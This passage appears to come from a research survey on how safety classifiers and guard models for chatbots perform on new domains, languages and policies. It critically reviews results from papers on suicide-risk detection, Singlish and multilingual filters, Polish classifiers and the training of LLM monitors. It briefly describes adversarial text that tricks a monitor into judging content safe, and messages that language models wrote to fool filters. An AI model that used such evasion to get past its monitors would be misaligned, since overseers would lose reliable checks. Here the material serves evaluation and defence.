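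*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison. Song and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on about 186,000 posts from the same two Reddit forums and tested it on 1,605 posts written by a language model, all of which express suicidal thoughts only indirectly. Recall was 96.7% on Reddit and 88.5% on the machine-written posts. It therefore fell 8 points with machine authorship and indirect wording combined, compared with 60 points for IBM's detector on the chatbot logs. Song and colleagues used far more training data and a different classifier, which may account for some of the difference. Still, recall mostly held up on machine-written posts that stayed on the subject of the forums.

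Prompting a larger model was not a reliable substitute in these tests. GPT-5 caught 52% of the machine-written posts when the prompt asked for a balanced expert judgment and 99% when it told the model to err on the side of caution. With the cautious prompt, GPT-5 also flagged about 82% of the posts from the teenagers' forum, a figure inferred from its scores on Reddit.

### Retraining with harmless text from the logs

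In the fourth experiment, Zhang and Ren widened the range of subjects in the training data. They ran the first detector over the logs and had people check what it flagged. They then removed duplicates from the false alarms, selected a varied set and added it to the training data as a third class, "neutral". The new detector classifies text as self-harm, teenagers' posts or neutral, and the program then merges the last two into "harmless". The full dataset, including validation and test items, still had 40,000 items in three equal classes, so about 13,000 were false alarms from the logs.

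The fifth experiment dropped the teenagers' posts. Its detector had only two classes, with SuicideWatch posts as examples of violations and false alarms from the logs as harmless examples. The counts in the table were calculated from the published rates.

| Harmless training examples | Violations caught in the logs, of 89 | False alarms, of 19,911 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' posts | 32 | 74 | 30% |
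| Teenagers' posts and log text | 83 | 18 | 82% |
| Log text only | 85 | 28 | 75% |

Both retrained detectors did far better on the logs, where the difference between them was small enough to be due to chance. But on the contexts in PR Insights, the detector trained without teenagers' posts had a false-positive rate of 1.0%, while the three-class detector's was 0.2%. Keeping the old harmless examples seems to have helped with text that resembled neither the forums nor the logs.

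Retraining appears to have barely reduced performance on the original Reddit test, although Zhang and Ren did not run either retrained model on it. They tested each detector on a split of its own dataset. The three-class detector had a recall of 96.9% and a false-positive rate of 2.0%, and the two-class detector had 96.4% and 1.6%. Precision fell by 2 points for the three-class detector, but only because a third of its test items were violations instead of half. The two-class detector's split contained no teenagers' posts, so its false-positive rate on them is unknown.

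Zhang and Ren also don't say whether the 20,000 log items used for testing exclude those used for training. Any overlap would inflate the gains. On two public benchmarks, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, the retrained detectors had high accuracy but low precision, recall and F1. Zhang and Ren blame the benchmarks, which contain few self-harm cases and some labels they consider wrong. Their example is a user's question, labeled as self-harm, about how to encourage his wife to exceed 600 pounds. That label is at least defensible, since their own definition of self-harm includes eating disorders. The low scores could equally mean that the detectors had adapted to IBM's logs and not to chatbot conversations in general.

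### Harmless examples and added violations

For the false alarms, the results support the second explanation. Machine paraphrasing hardly changed the false-positive rate, while adding harmless text on more subjects cut false alarms in the logs by three quarters. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the added text differed from Reddit posts in authorship and format as well as subject. Scoring the human prompts and machine replies in the logs separately would have helped to separate these effects.

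The rise in recall from 36% to 93% is harder to explain, because training a detector on more harmless examples from the logs would normally make it flag less. Zhang and Ren mention only harmless examples. DeLuca and colleagues, who report identical scores for the three-class detector on the same tests, say that its training data also included some true violations from the logs. If so, those violations may have produced much of the gain.

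The added violations probably didn't produce the whole gain in recall. Zhang and Ren searched for log examples among items the first detector had flagged, so any violations they found were of a kind it already recognised. Yet the three-class detector caught at least 51 test violations that the first had missed. The harmless log examples may have helped by making format useless as a cue. If the detector had learned to associate violations with long, personal forum posts, it would have missed one-line prompts until further training weakened that association. The harmless examples account for the drop in false alarms, but no experiment added violations alone, so it is unclear which kind of example did more for recall.

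Zhang and Ren's choice of harmless examples also mattered. They used 13,000 of the first detector's false alarms. That detector already classified 99.6% of harmless log items correctly, so 13,000 harmless items picked at random would have contained only about 50 of its mistakes. At its precision of 30%, people would have had to check about 19,000 flagged items to find 13,000 false alarms, or even more, since duplicates were removed.

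### The same problem in customer service

The harmless examples in synthetic training dialogues can be equally narrow. If they are all polite questions about orders, the classifier may treat any mention of death as self-harm, even when a customer writes that a battery keeps dying or that an app is killing them. *MindGuard* (2026), which trained classifiers for mental health support, counts metaphors such as "I'm drowning in work" as safe, along with symptoms of depression without suicidal thoughts. An operator can generate such harmless examples before launch, much as Sun and colleagues generated a harmless twin for each violation.

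General guard models make similar mistakes on subjects closer to business. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Llama Guard flagged 48.8% of a set of prudent financial advice and 18.3% of a set of good medical advice, while a GPT-4o judge flagged nothing in either set. Llama Guard has a category for specialised advice, which apparently flags advice on these subjects whether or not it is harmful. A bank that used Llama Guard to filter its chatbot's replies could block many correct answers.

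The effect of the paraphrasing, by contrast, doesn't predict how well a classifier trained on machine text will work on messages from human customers. That shift may well be harder, because Shen and colleagues found that human posts were more varied than the language models' texts, so human messages may be more varied than the classifier's training data. The labels also have different origins. Zhang and Ren's came from two forums, whereas a generator writes each synthetic dialogue to fit a stated rule, so an operator who finds that the labels don't match the policy can correct the instructions and generate the data again.

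## Other languages, dialects and groups of users

Human messages vary partly because people write in different languages and dialects. A bank's chatbot in Singapore may receive English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil, sometimes mixed in one message, while the synthetic dialogues used to train its classifier may all be in standard English.

### A small classifier for Singapore

Many Singaporeans write in Singlish, an English-based creole with words from Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that screens both prompts and replies for hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct. GovTech, which also built the off-topic filter, offers the classifier to public services.

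An embedding model from OpenAI converts the text into 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A small network with 0.85 million parameters then turns those numbers into a score for each category and a separate verdict of safe or unsafe. Only the small network needs training, which takes about a minute on an ordinary processor. Because the embedding model handles many languages, some of what the network learns from Singlish can carry over to Chinese or Malay.

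The training set has 26,207 texts. About 78% are comments from Singaporean forums and 14% come from public English datasets. The other 8% are synthetic texts that GPT-4o-mini produced by rewriting forum comments as questions to a chatbot, keeping the slang and any harmful content. Three language models labelled every text, and Tan and colleagues discarded the texts on which the models disagreed.

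On GovTech's own test set, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 77%, compared with 27% for both Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and Llama Guard 4 (12 billion). The scores were closer on the general English tests. On BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, LionGuard 2 scored 74%, compared with 68% for Llama Guard 3 and 67% for Llama Guard 4. It trailed them on OpenAI's moderation dataset, with 71% against 82% and 78%.

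Most of the advantage on local text seems to come from local training data. The classifier's average F1 was 80.3% when trained only on the forum comments, 45.3% when trained only on the public English data, and 81.5% when trained on both. The final training set has over five times as many forum comments as public English texts, so quantity may explain part of the difference if the experiment used the same proportions. Tan and colleagues report no comparable test of the synthetic questions.

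Local data also improved a large guard model. In a pilot experiment, Llama Guard 3 fine-tuned on Singlish texts scored an F1 of 89.8% on a separate Singlish test, where the untuned model scores about 55%. It outscored the small classifier, which reached 85.8% in the same pilot, but fine-tuning it took 16 hours on a data-centre GPU.

The choice of embedding model mattered as much as the data. When Tan and colleagues substituted five other embedding models, the best F1 on that Singlish test fell from 88% to 64%. They kept the threshold at 0.5 throughout, so a misplaced threshold could explain some of the loss.

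### What existing filters miss

Many of the same researchers built the separate test, RabakBench. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,341 Singlish messages for it. Some are forum comments or rewritten versions of them, and language models wrote others to fool five existing filters. GPT-4o-mini then translated all the messages into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, using examples that human translators had approved.

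The table gives F1 for violations, which make up 77% of the messages. A program that flags everything would therefore score 87%.

| Classifier | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88% | 88% | 78% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 82% | 87% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79% | 82% | 84% | 83% |
| WildGuard 7B | 79% | 69% | 39% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 61% | 54% | 66% | 74% |
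| Llama Guard 3 8B | 55% | 53% | 53% | 47% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 67% | 1% | 18% | 1% |
| A program that always answers "unsafe" | 87% | 87% | 87% | 87% |

(One table in *LIONGUARD 2* swaps the Chinese and Malay scores. The order here matches another table in the same paper and the rival models' scores in *Lost in Localization*.)

The low scores mainly reflect missed violations. Llama Guard 3's F1 of 55% on Singlish implies that it caught between 38% and 49% of the violations, whatever its false-positive rate, and WildGuard caught under 2% of the Tamil violations. The high scores are harder to interpret because flagging more harmless messages lowers the score only slightly on this test. Llama Guard 4 did better on Tamil than on Singlish, perhaps because it flags unfamiliar text more readily.

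Chua and colleagues compare WildGuard's 47% average here with its 86% on standard English benchmarks. But WildGuard scored 79% on Singlish, so most of that gap comes from Malay and Tamil. Measuring the effect of dialect alone would require translating the Singlish messages into standard English and running the same filters on both versions.

LionGuard 2 also has two advantages on RabakBench. The same three language models labelled its training data and the benchmark, using the same six categories, so it had learned the benchmark's definition of a violation. The messages designed to fool filters targeted its predecessor and four rivals, including Llama Guard 3 and Amazon's filter, but not LionGuard 2. Another rival, gpt-oss-safeguard, did well without local training, but it received the benchmark's categories as its written policy. Some of the local gap may therefore come from different definitions,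 which can be corrected without fine-tuning if a model accepts a written policy.

Local exaggeration can cause false alarms. Singaporeans use the phrase "jump down MRT track", a reference to the city's metro, to express frustration. Human annotators recognised this, but most of the filters flagged it as a serious risk of self-harm.

Translation can hide such problems. The Chinese, Malay and Tamil messages in RabakBench keep the labels of the Singlish originals, even if a translated idiom no longer sounds like an idiom. A translated Singaporean forum comment may also differ from what a Tamil speaker would write.

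Tan and colleagues therefore had native speakers write 391 test messages, some of them deliberately tricky. Judging by the published accuracy and F1, LionGuard 2 caught 91 of 98 violations in Chinese but also flagged 10 of 19 harmless messages. In Malay, it caught 113 of 139 violations and flagged 8 of 27 harmless messages. In Tamil, its accuracy was 41%, while always answering "unsafe" would have given 67%. Two combinations of errors fit the Tamil scores, and in both, LionGuard 2 flagged a larger share of the harmless messages than of the violations. This would have been hard to predict from its F1 of 67% on RabakBench's translated Tamil.

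When Tan and colleagues added Malay and Tamil translations by GPT-4o-mini to a classifier's Singlish training data, the classifier's F1 on RabakBench's Tamil messages fell from 51% to 23%. They suspect that the translations lost some of the toxicity or got the context wrong, which would leave harmless-sounding texts labelled "unsafe".

### Training in every language or relying on transfer

Developers who want to cover many languages often have to use translated data because few labelled examples exist. They can translate the training data into every language they want to support, or translate it into a few and hope the classifier transfers to the rest.

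Shan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SEALGuard*, took the first approach for English and nine languages used in Southeast Asia: Burmese, Chinese, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. They translated 29,604 English prompts with Google Translate. They then fine-tuned SeaLLM, a regional language model with 7 billion parameters, on 5% of the prompts in all ten languages by training a small set of added weights. They tested on 90% of the prompts, and no prompt appeared in both sets, even in different languages.

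Fine-tuning raised recall from 15% to 97% and F1 from 26% to 98%. The false-positive rate, calculated from the published precision, was about 0.6%. Shan and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model had the highest F1 in all ten languages. Llama Guard 3's recall was 59% on English violations and 50% on the translations, while the recall of OpenAI's moderation model fell from 60% to 29%.

However, the 72-point gain in F1 doesn't measure how much training in each language helped. SeaLLM had not been trained as a safety classifier, so it would probably have gained a great deal from the English examples alone. Shan and colleagues did not test that. Also, the harmless prompts come from one dataset of general instructions and the violations from several others, so the model could have learned to tell the datasets apart instead of recognising violations, and translation would not remove that shortcut.

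In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) took the second approach. They started with XLM-RoBERTa, a language model trained on text in 100 languages. To choose training languages, they translated one set of prompts into all 100, averaged the model's internal representations for each language, and grouped similar languages into eight clusters. They picked one or two widely used languages from each cluster, 13 in total, and translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12.

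The table shows F1 scores for the larger version of CREST, which has 560 million parameters. English is the only language in the table that was in the safety training data. The first column of scores gives the average over six translated test sets. The second gives the score on one of the six, JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless counterparts.

| Language | Average of six tests | JailbreakBench |
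|---|---|---|
| English | 86.3% | 78.1% |
| Javanese | 86.3% | 74.9% |
| Slovenian | 86.3% | 74.4% |
| Galician | 86.1% | 77.9% |
| Marathi | 85.6% | 73.4% |
| Georgian | 85.0% | 74.2% |
| Thai | 84.7% | 68.6% |
| Sinhala | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| Afrikaans | 84.0% | 75.0% |
| Hausa | 83.9% | 71.5% |
| Pashto | 83.7% | 73.7% |
| Icelandic | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The average never falls more than 4 points below English. The drops on JailbreakBench are larger, and the Thai score there is barely above the 67% that a program would get by flagging every request, if half of them are harmful. The JailbreakBench results matter more to an operator worried about false alarms.

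Bansal and Mishra also tested a classifier trained only on Hindi, which had an F1 of 83.9% on Assamese and 86.1% on Sindhi. Classifiers trained on those languages scored 84.7% and 85.6%, so translating the training data into the target language raised F1 by 0.8 points for Assamese and lowered it by 0.5 points for Sindhi.

Training on a related language helped more in some regions than in others. Training on Hindi beat training on Chinese by 3.6 points on six Indian languages, while Chinese beat Hindi by only 0.8 points on six languages of East and Southeast Asia. Bansal and Mishra did not compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen at random, so most of the transfer may come from XLM-RoBERTa itself rather than from the clusters.

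CREST and SEALGuard share a weakness because both rely on machine translation for training and testing. A classifier can do well on such a test by learning how translation software phrases a harmful request. Translated prompts also keep the concerns of the people who wrote the English originals, and they contain few of the abbreviations, local insults and mixed languages that customers use. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test that people collected with local norms in mind, the larger CREST model had an F1 of only 57%, while the smaller one scored 69% and the rival DuoGuard scored 77%. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this result shows the limits of translated data. It may also reflect a concept shift, since what counts as offensive varies between cultures.

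### Synthetic prompts in the style of the test

A developer can generate examples in the target language that imitate how people will write to the chatbot, rather than translate existing ones. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tried this in Polish. They fine-tuned HerBERT, a Polish language model with 124 million parameters, to detect hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm.

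Most of their training texts were statements, but the 520 prompts in their main test, Gadzi Język, are commands, such as "write how to" followed by something illegal. They had a GPT-5 model write Polish commands about crime and sex. For self-harm, a content filter blocked about 90% of the requests, so they built commands from templates instead. The synthetic examples made up about 5% of the 26,248 training texts.

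Removing all the synthetic examples lowered the average F1 over the five categories from 0.633 to 0.472 on Gadzi Język. Górski and colleagues conclude that data and recalibration matter more than training settings, since 62 combinations of settings changed the average by less than 2 points. But they measured that variation on validation text that resembled the training data. On Gadzi Język, a different loss function lowered the score by 13 points, and replacing HerBERT with another Polish model in an earlier experiment lowered it by 32. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that synthetic data in the right style helped much more than fine adjustments to the settings.

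The most striking gain in *Baszta*, a rise in F1 for crime from 0.675 to 0.985 after the team added synthetic crime prompts, is misleading. Of the 520 test prompts, 505 are about crime, so flagging every prompt as crime also gives 0.985. An earlier version without the synthetic prompts reached the same score.

Recalibration has a similar problem. Górski and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw score *z* by a number *T* before converting it to a probability. With a threshold *t* on that probability, the classifier flags a text when

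*z* > *T* × ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

For any one category, applying a temperature *T* and then a threshold *t* is equivalent to using a different threshold on the raw score, so it can't change how prompts are ranked. *T* and *t* were chosen on 172 prompts from Gadzi Język and tested on the other 348. Average F1 was 0.493 with the original threshold, 0.603 with new thresholds, and 0.699 with temperatures as well. The gain from adding temperatures must have come from cut-offs that the search over thresholds alone had not tried.

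For crime, the chosen values were *T* = 4.3 and *t* = 0.025. Under the formula, the classifier flags any text whose original probability of being about crime exceeds roughly one in seven million. Górski and colleagues found that it flagged every safe text they gave it. Gadzi Język contains no safe prompts, so tuning on the 172 prompts did not penalise false positives. When they chose new values using data that included 1,741 safe texts, the false-positive rate fell to 5.5%, but average F1 on Gadzi Język fell to 0.496, almost the same as before any adjustment.

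Baszta was also compared with Sójka, a Polish classifier of similar size trained on about 6,900 social media texts labelled by volunteers. With thresholds set on the same data, the two classifiers had different strengths.

| Test | Baszta: F1 | Baszta: false positives | Sójka: F1 | Sójka: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying (KLEJ CBD) | 0.671 | 10% | 0.438 | 9% |
| Translated harmful prompts (PolyGuard-PL) | 0.562 | 36% | 0.475 | 20% |
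| Hate speech test cases (HateCheck-PL) | 0.644 | 33% | 0.767 | 66% |
| Moderated social media posts (BAN-PL) | 0.667 | 86% | 0.754 | 23% |

Sójka clearly outperformed Baszta on the social media posts, with a higher F1 and far fewer false alarms. The test labels record whether moderators removed a post. Many posts that stayed up are full of profanity, which Baszta is supposed to flag, so its poor result is partly due to concept shift. Sójka was trained on volunteers' labels for similar material and evidently learned a definition closer to the moderators'.

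Górski and colleagues admit that they wrote the synthetic prompts as commands because the test consists of commands. They found no copied test prompts in the training data, but their check would not detect paraphrases. They also chose their best model by its results on Gadzi Język. The scores therefore do not show how Baszta would handle a style its developers had not anticipated. Operators can still use the method legitimately. For example, a bank that knows its customers write short commands should generate short commands, then test on messages it did not consult when writing the generator's instructions.

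PolyGuard-PL offers some independent evidence that the style transferred. Some of its prompts, both harmful and harmless, use role-play or a fictional scenario. Baszta's F1 was 1.9 points lower on these than on plain prompts, while Sójka's was 8.7 points lower. Chance could explain the difference between the two drops, but only barely.

### When language and length change together

A much larger drop occurred at PAN 2026, a set of public competitions in text analysis. One task was to decide whether a language model's written reasoning was safe, given the user's query. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 0.834 in validation and 0.448 in the test. A simple classifier based on word counts scored lower in validation (0.793) but higher in the test (0.500).

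The training texts were all in one language and were typically 8,000 to 12,000 characters long. The test texts averaged 424 characters and covered more than 15 languages. Condrey did not test the effects of length and language separately, but CREST's results suggest that language is unlikely to explain the whole drop. CREST uses the same base model, and even its Hindi-only version did well on East and Southeast Asian languages when the translated test otherwise resembled the training data.

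Condrey's best entry used Claude Sonnet to judge whether the query was harmful and more than 100 patterns in 22 languages to detect refusals, without training on the reasoning texts. It labelled a text safe if the query was harmless or the model had refused. This scored 0.640, and combining it with other prompted verdicts raised the score to 0.660. The method works only where harm is visible in the query, so it would not catch a chatbot that invents a refund policy in reply to an innocent question.

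Condrey also fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on 3,000 synthetic multilingual examples to find the unsafe steps within each text. The results were worse than giving every step the label of the whole text, though Condrey does not report by how much. That baseline was hard to beat because most texts in the test had the same label on nearly all their steps. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether synthetic examples in more languages would have improved the verdict on the whole text.

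### Who gets the false alarms

These studies provide little evidence about particular groups of users. RabakBench comes closest to measuring errors on a dialect, but it has no standard English version of its messages. None of the six papers reports error rates by the writer's age or by whether the writer is a native speaker.

Tests with altered spelling are a weak substitute for tests on messages from non-native speakers, because random edits don't imitate their different choices of words and sentence structures. When Tan and colleagues added random misspellings and changes of case and punctuation to RabakBench's Singlish messages, LionGuard 2's F1 fell by 1.5 points and that of OpenAI's moderation model fell by 12. When Górski and colleagues removed the accents from Polish letters, as people often do when typing quickly, 2.6% of Baszta's category labels changed. Repeating characters changed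 14.6% of them.

A classifier's errors can depend on what a message mentions as well as on how its writer spells. On HateCheck-PL, Baszta wrongly flagged 43% to 49% of the sentences in two categories of harmless references to groups of people. A classifier might therefore wrongly flag customers more often when they mention their religion or disability while asking for help, though the test measured the content of sentences, not the identity of their writers.

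Song and colleagues' cautious GPT-5 prompt raised many false alarms on a teenagers' forum. To tell whether teenagers are at a disadvantage, we would need a matching set of harmless posts by adults.

An operator's overall false-positive rate can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose 5% of a bank's harmless messages come from customers writing in a second language, and the classifier flags 6% of those but 1.8% of the rest. The overall rate is about 2%, which looks acceptable, but the second-language writers get more than three times as many false alarms per message. A random sample of 300 harmless messages would include only about 15 from this group, so the bank would need to sample the group separately to notice the difference.

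## What labelled data from the new setting adds

A bank that labels a sample of its customers' messages to measure errors can also train its classifier on that sample. Between 50 and 100 labelled conversations per class brought Advani's logistic regression close to its score on unseen tasks, and BARRED and Fence made large gains with synthetic examples. All of these examples came from the task the classifier then had to do, but many operators have labels only for a neighbouring task, such as a different rule or another client's chatbot.

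### Training on a related task

In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) measured how much labels for one task help with another. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters. Each model reads a rule and a text, then answers "1" if the text violates the rule or "0" if it doesn't. Its score is the probability of "1" divided by the combined probability of "1" and "0".

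The target task was spotting harmful actions in agent transcripts. Martin and Roger had about 4,000 of these transcripts from four simulated environments, and used two environments for training and two for testing. The other training sets were synthetic conversations about cyber harm, synthetic conversations about chemical harm, and film reviews labelled as positive or negative. For the cyber set, a language model generated ten kinds of user and 200 scenarios, then wrote many requests and replies for each combination. Its instructions were to avoid grey areas, so most cases should be clear-cut. Claude Opus 4.5 checked the labels.

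Training on the cyber conversations, the closest task, recovered 75% of the gain from training on the target task itself. That share is

(AUROC after related training − AUROC before) / (AUROC after target training − AUROC before)

For example, if the untrained model had an AUROC of 0.80 and target training raised it to 0.92, related training would raise it to 0.89. Training on the chemical conversations or the film reviews helped less. But on a second test task, the model trained on film reviews did surprisingly well. Martin and Roger suspect this is partly because the untrained model's scores on that test were so poorly calibrated.

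The 75% compares training sets of very different sizes, so it does not show how useful one related label is relative to one target label. The cyber training set had about 42,000 conversations, and the target training set had about 3,000 transcripts. The target-trained model was also tested on two environments that were not in its training data. An operator that labels its own traffic does not face that shift, so target labels might give it a larger gain than they did here.

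Related data still helped when some target data was available. Martin and Roger added more and more cyber conversations to the target transcripts, giving each example the rule for its own task. Results on the target task were still improving when the cyber conversations outnumbered the transcripts 14 to 1. An operator with 300 labelled conversations from a new client might therefore benefit from adding several thousand from an old one. They ran this test only on the 8-billion-parameter model, so the best ratio for other models could differ.

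Some resistance to attacks also carried over. Martin and Roger added text to the cyber requests to trick the classifier into answering "0". Training on these requests made the classifier better at resisting similar text in the agent transcripts, even though that text appeared in the agent's messages rather than the user's. The benefit depended on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. At a well-chosen rate, training without the added text worked almost as well.

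Training on one-digit answers helped even when the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model's AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.94 after cyber training. Martin and Roger also used the model's reasoning to replace human labels. They had the model reason about each unlabelled text and give a verdict, then trained it to give the same verdict without reasoning first. After five rounds, it performed nearly as well as a model trained on the true labels.

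An operator with plenty of unlabelled traffic could try this, but the method can't correct a misunderstanding that the model repeats every time it reasons. The benefit may also depend on the model. In a preliminary test on gpt-oss-20b, training on one-digit answers led to only small and inconsistent improvements in the verdicts the model gave after reasoning.

### Two failures to follow the new prompt

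Related training can also make a classifier worse. Martin and Roger found two such failures, which they call overflowing and sticking.

**Overflowing** is when a model flags more than its prompt covers. After training on cyber harm, the model also flagged requests about chemical harm and misinformation, although its prompt covered only cyber attacks. In the training data, every violation was a cyber request and everything else was harmless, so a model could label all of it correctly by learning to flag anything harmful instead of only cyber attacks.

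The same could happen to a shop that trains a classifier to detect unauthorised refund promises. If all the harmless training examples are good replies, the classifier may learn to flag bad replies in general, including rude ones that promise nothing. Adding rude replies labelled "0" would teach it to distinguish rudeness from unauthorised promises.

In **sticking**, the model keeps applying the old rule to text that looks familiar. Martin and Roger gave the cyber-trained model more cyber conversations but asked whether the user was French. The model still tended to answer yes when the request was harmful, which it had not done before training. Every training example had asked the same question, so the model could get every label right without using the question.

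Sticking did not affect the main transfer test, because agent transcripts look very different from the cyber conversations. It could affect a company that changes a rule for an existing chatbot, because customers will keep writing the same kind of message. DynaGuard tended to flag conversations even after the rule they broke had been deleted, which looks like the same failure. It was trained on thousands of policies, so training on varied rules doesn't always prevent the problem.

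A general test of instruction following, such as IFEval, may not reveal the problem. Qwen3-8B scored 0.854 on IFEval before cyber training and 0.856 after. An operator should run the classifier on its old training conversations with a new rule that changes the correct answers.

### Instruction training and contradictory policies

Martin and Roger largely corrected both failures by training the model on general instructions after the classification training. They took 200,000 requests from a public dataset and had Qwen3 write the answers, so that this stage would not also teach the model a new style. Accuracy on the original classification task fell only slightly.

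The order of classification training and instruction training matters because training averages errors across tokens. Each classification example contributes one token, the "1" or "0", while each general answer contributes about 4,000. With 3,000 classification examples, there is one classification token for every 267,000 others. When Martin and Roger shuffled all the examples together, much of the benefit of classification training disappeared. When they did the classification training first, the benefit remained after instruction training at all three model sizes. Multiplying the classification examples' share of the loss by 125 also reduced the dilution.

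In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) address the cause of sticking in the classification data itself. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the same texts under contradictory policies. For each of seven kinds of harm, they wrote one moderate policy and four stricter or looser versions. For some harms, they also made small changes to definitions, such as removing one group from a list of protected groups. A post could then violate one policy and be acceptable under another, so a model that ignored the policy would get many labels wrong.

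On Chakrabarti and colleagues' own test data, the CoPE model had an F1 of 91% for hate speech and 73% for harassment, compared with 87% and 30% for GPT-4o. On Ethos, a public hate-speech dataset, both models scored 84%. The test policies were new versions of policies on the same seven harms, so the results don't show that the model could apply a refund rule. Chakrabarti and colleagues also did not compare it with the same base model trained on consistent policies, which would have isolated the effect of the contradictions.

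When its returns policy changes, a retailer could label one set of conversations under both the old and the new policy. It could first check that each policy is clearly worded, using a method from *CoPE*. Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword each policy, then used an automated system to label the same texts under both wordings. They revised the policy until the two sets of labels agreed closely, with an F1 above 0.9. If two wordings of a rule give different labels, the rule needs clarifying before the retailer pays for annotation.

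### A written policy or tens of thousands of labels

An operator may be able to avoid collecting labels altogether by using a model that takes a policy as input. OpenAI recommends this approach when a harm is new or changing, the subject is too nuanced for a small classifier, or there are too few examples to train one. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) repeats the company's caveat that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. It gives no scores for those classifiers, so the size of their advantage is unknown.

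OpenAI's comparison covers only models that take policies as input. Each model classified a text under several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if every classification was right.

| Model | Texts with every verdict correct |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, before further training to apply written policies | 32.5% |

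These scores understate how accurate the models are on each policy. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right on only 48% of texts. The 14-point gain over gpt-oss-120b still shows that a model can benefit from training even when it reads the policy.

Newer results mostly support OpenAI's claim about labels but suggest that far fewer than tens of thousands may be enough. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compares a small classifier trained only on labels with GuardReasoner-1B, a guard model trained to reason before its verdict. The small classifier's F1 was within 0.6 points of GuardReasoner's with a quarter of the training data, and higher with all of it. Most of the public benchmarks used have short texts or put the decisive content early, so the result may not hold for a long conversation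 in which the violation depends on a clause in the policy.

Meta obtained good results from a few hundred labels by using reinforcement learning. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct answer. In the method that Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, used, the model writes its reasoning and a verdict several times for each example. A program gives each attempt *i* a reward *R_i*, and training makes the better attempts more likely, using the weight

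*A_i* = (*R_i* − average reward for the example) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and six of eight attempts are correct. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has a weight of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that example. (Meta's full reward also depended on the length, format and quality of the reasoning.)

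On three of Meta's real moderation tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on a few hundred examples often matched or beat the same model fine-tuned on tens of thousands. Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce the number of examples further. They had Qwen3-8B classify each of 677 examples six times, then trained it separately on the examples where its answers varied and on those where all six were correct.

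| Training examples | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 |
| Model right all six times | 566 | 0.79 |
| Verdicts disagreed | 61 | 0.88 |

(The published counts, which include 76 examples that the model always got wrong, add up to 703, so at least one count is wrong.) An operator can find the examples where verdicts disagree before anyone labels them, and send only those to experts. That could save a lot of time, since a team of expert reviewers at Meta takes months to train and then produces a few hundred labels a week.

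The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues describe the reinforcement learning examples as high-quality and sampled in the same way as the data that defines the correct answers. If the tens of thousands of examples used for ordinary fine-tuning had noisier labels, some of the difference comes from label quality.

Reinforcement learning also needed careful tuning. On one task, processing 1,024 attempts per training step instead of 128 raised recall at 90% precision from 18% to 81%. The trained models tended to give scores close to 0 or 1, which made it hard to set a threshold. On another task, Liu and colleagues raised recall at 90% precision from 5% to 59% by having the model review the evidence after its first verdict and then decide again.

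Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, tested the detection of online abuse of women and gender minorities in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili. Existing models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, had poor recall, and fine-tuning on local labels improved detection. The full dataset has 3,022 labelled items, about 1,000 per language.

Random sampling would have found few violations to label, since an existing representative sample of 45,000 Kenyan posts contained only 17. The team therefore collected material through tip lines run by local organisations and through keyword searches, then used a model to select varied items and items it was unsure about. Annotators often disagreed, and after the first two batches the team had to clarify its definitions, including for gendered insults aimed at men. Labelling also exposed gaps in the written rule, and closing them could help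 a prompted model too.

The prompted models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. A current model with a detailed prompt may do considerably better, as GPT-6 Astra's results on coding agents' reports suggest.

### Labels from a live chatbot

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju et al., 2023) gives an early example of retraining a safety classifier on real conversations. Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public in August 2022. A safety classifier checked each reply and replaced unsafe ones with a stock response. The classifier was trained mainly on data from paid crowdworkers. After the launch, crowdworkers labelled a sample of the public's conversations with the chatbot, and Xu and colleagues added these to the training data. The table gives F1 scores for unsafe messages.

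| Test | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the public | 51.4% | 98.4% |
| BAD, from crowdworkers | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| WikiToxic, from Wikipedia pages | 84.0% | 84.4% |
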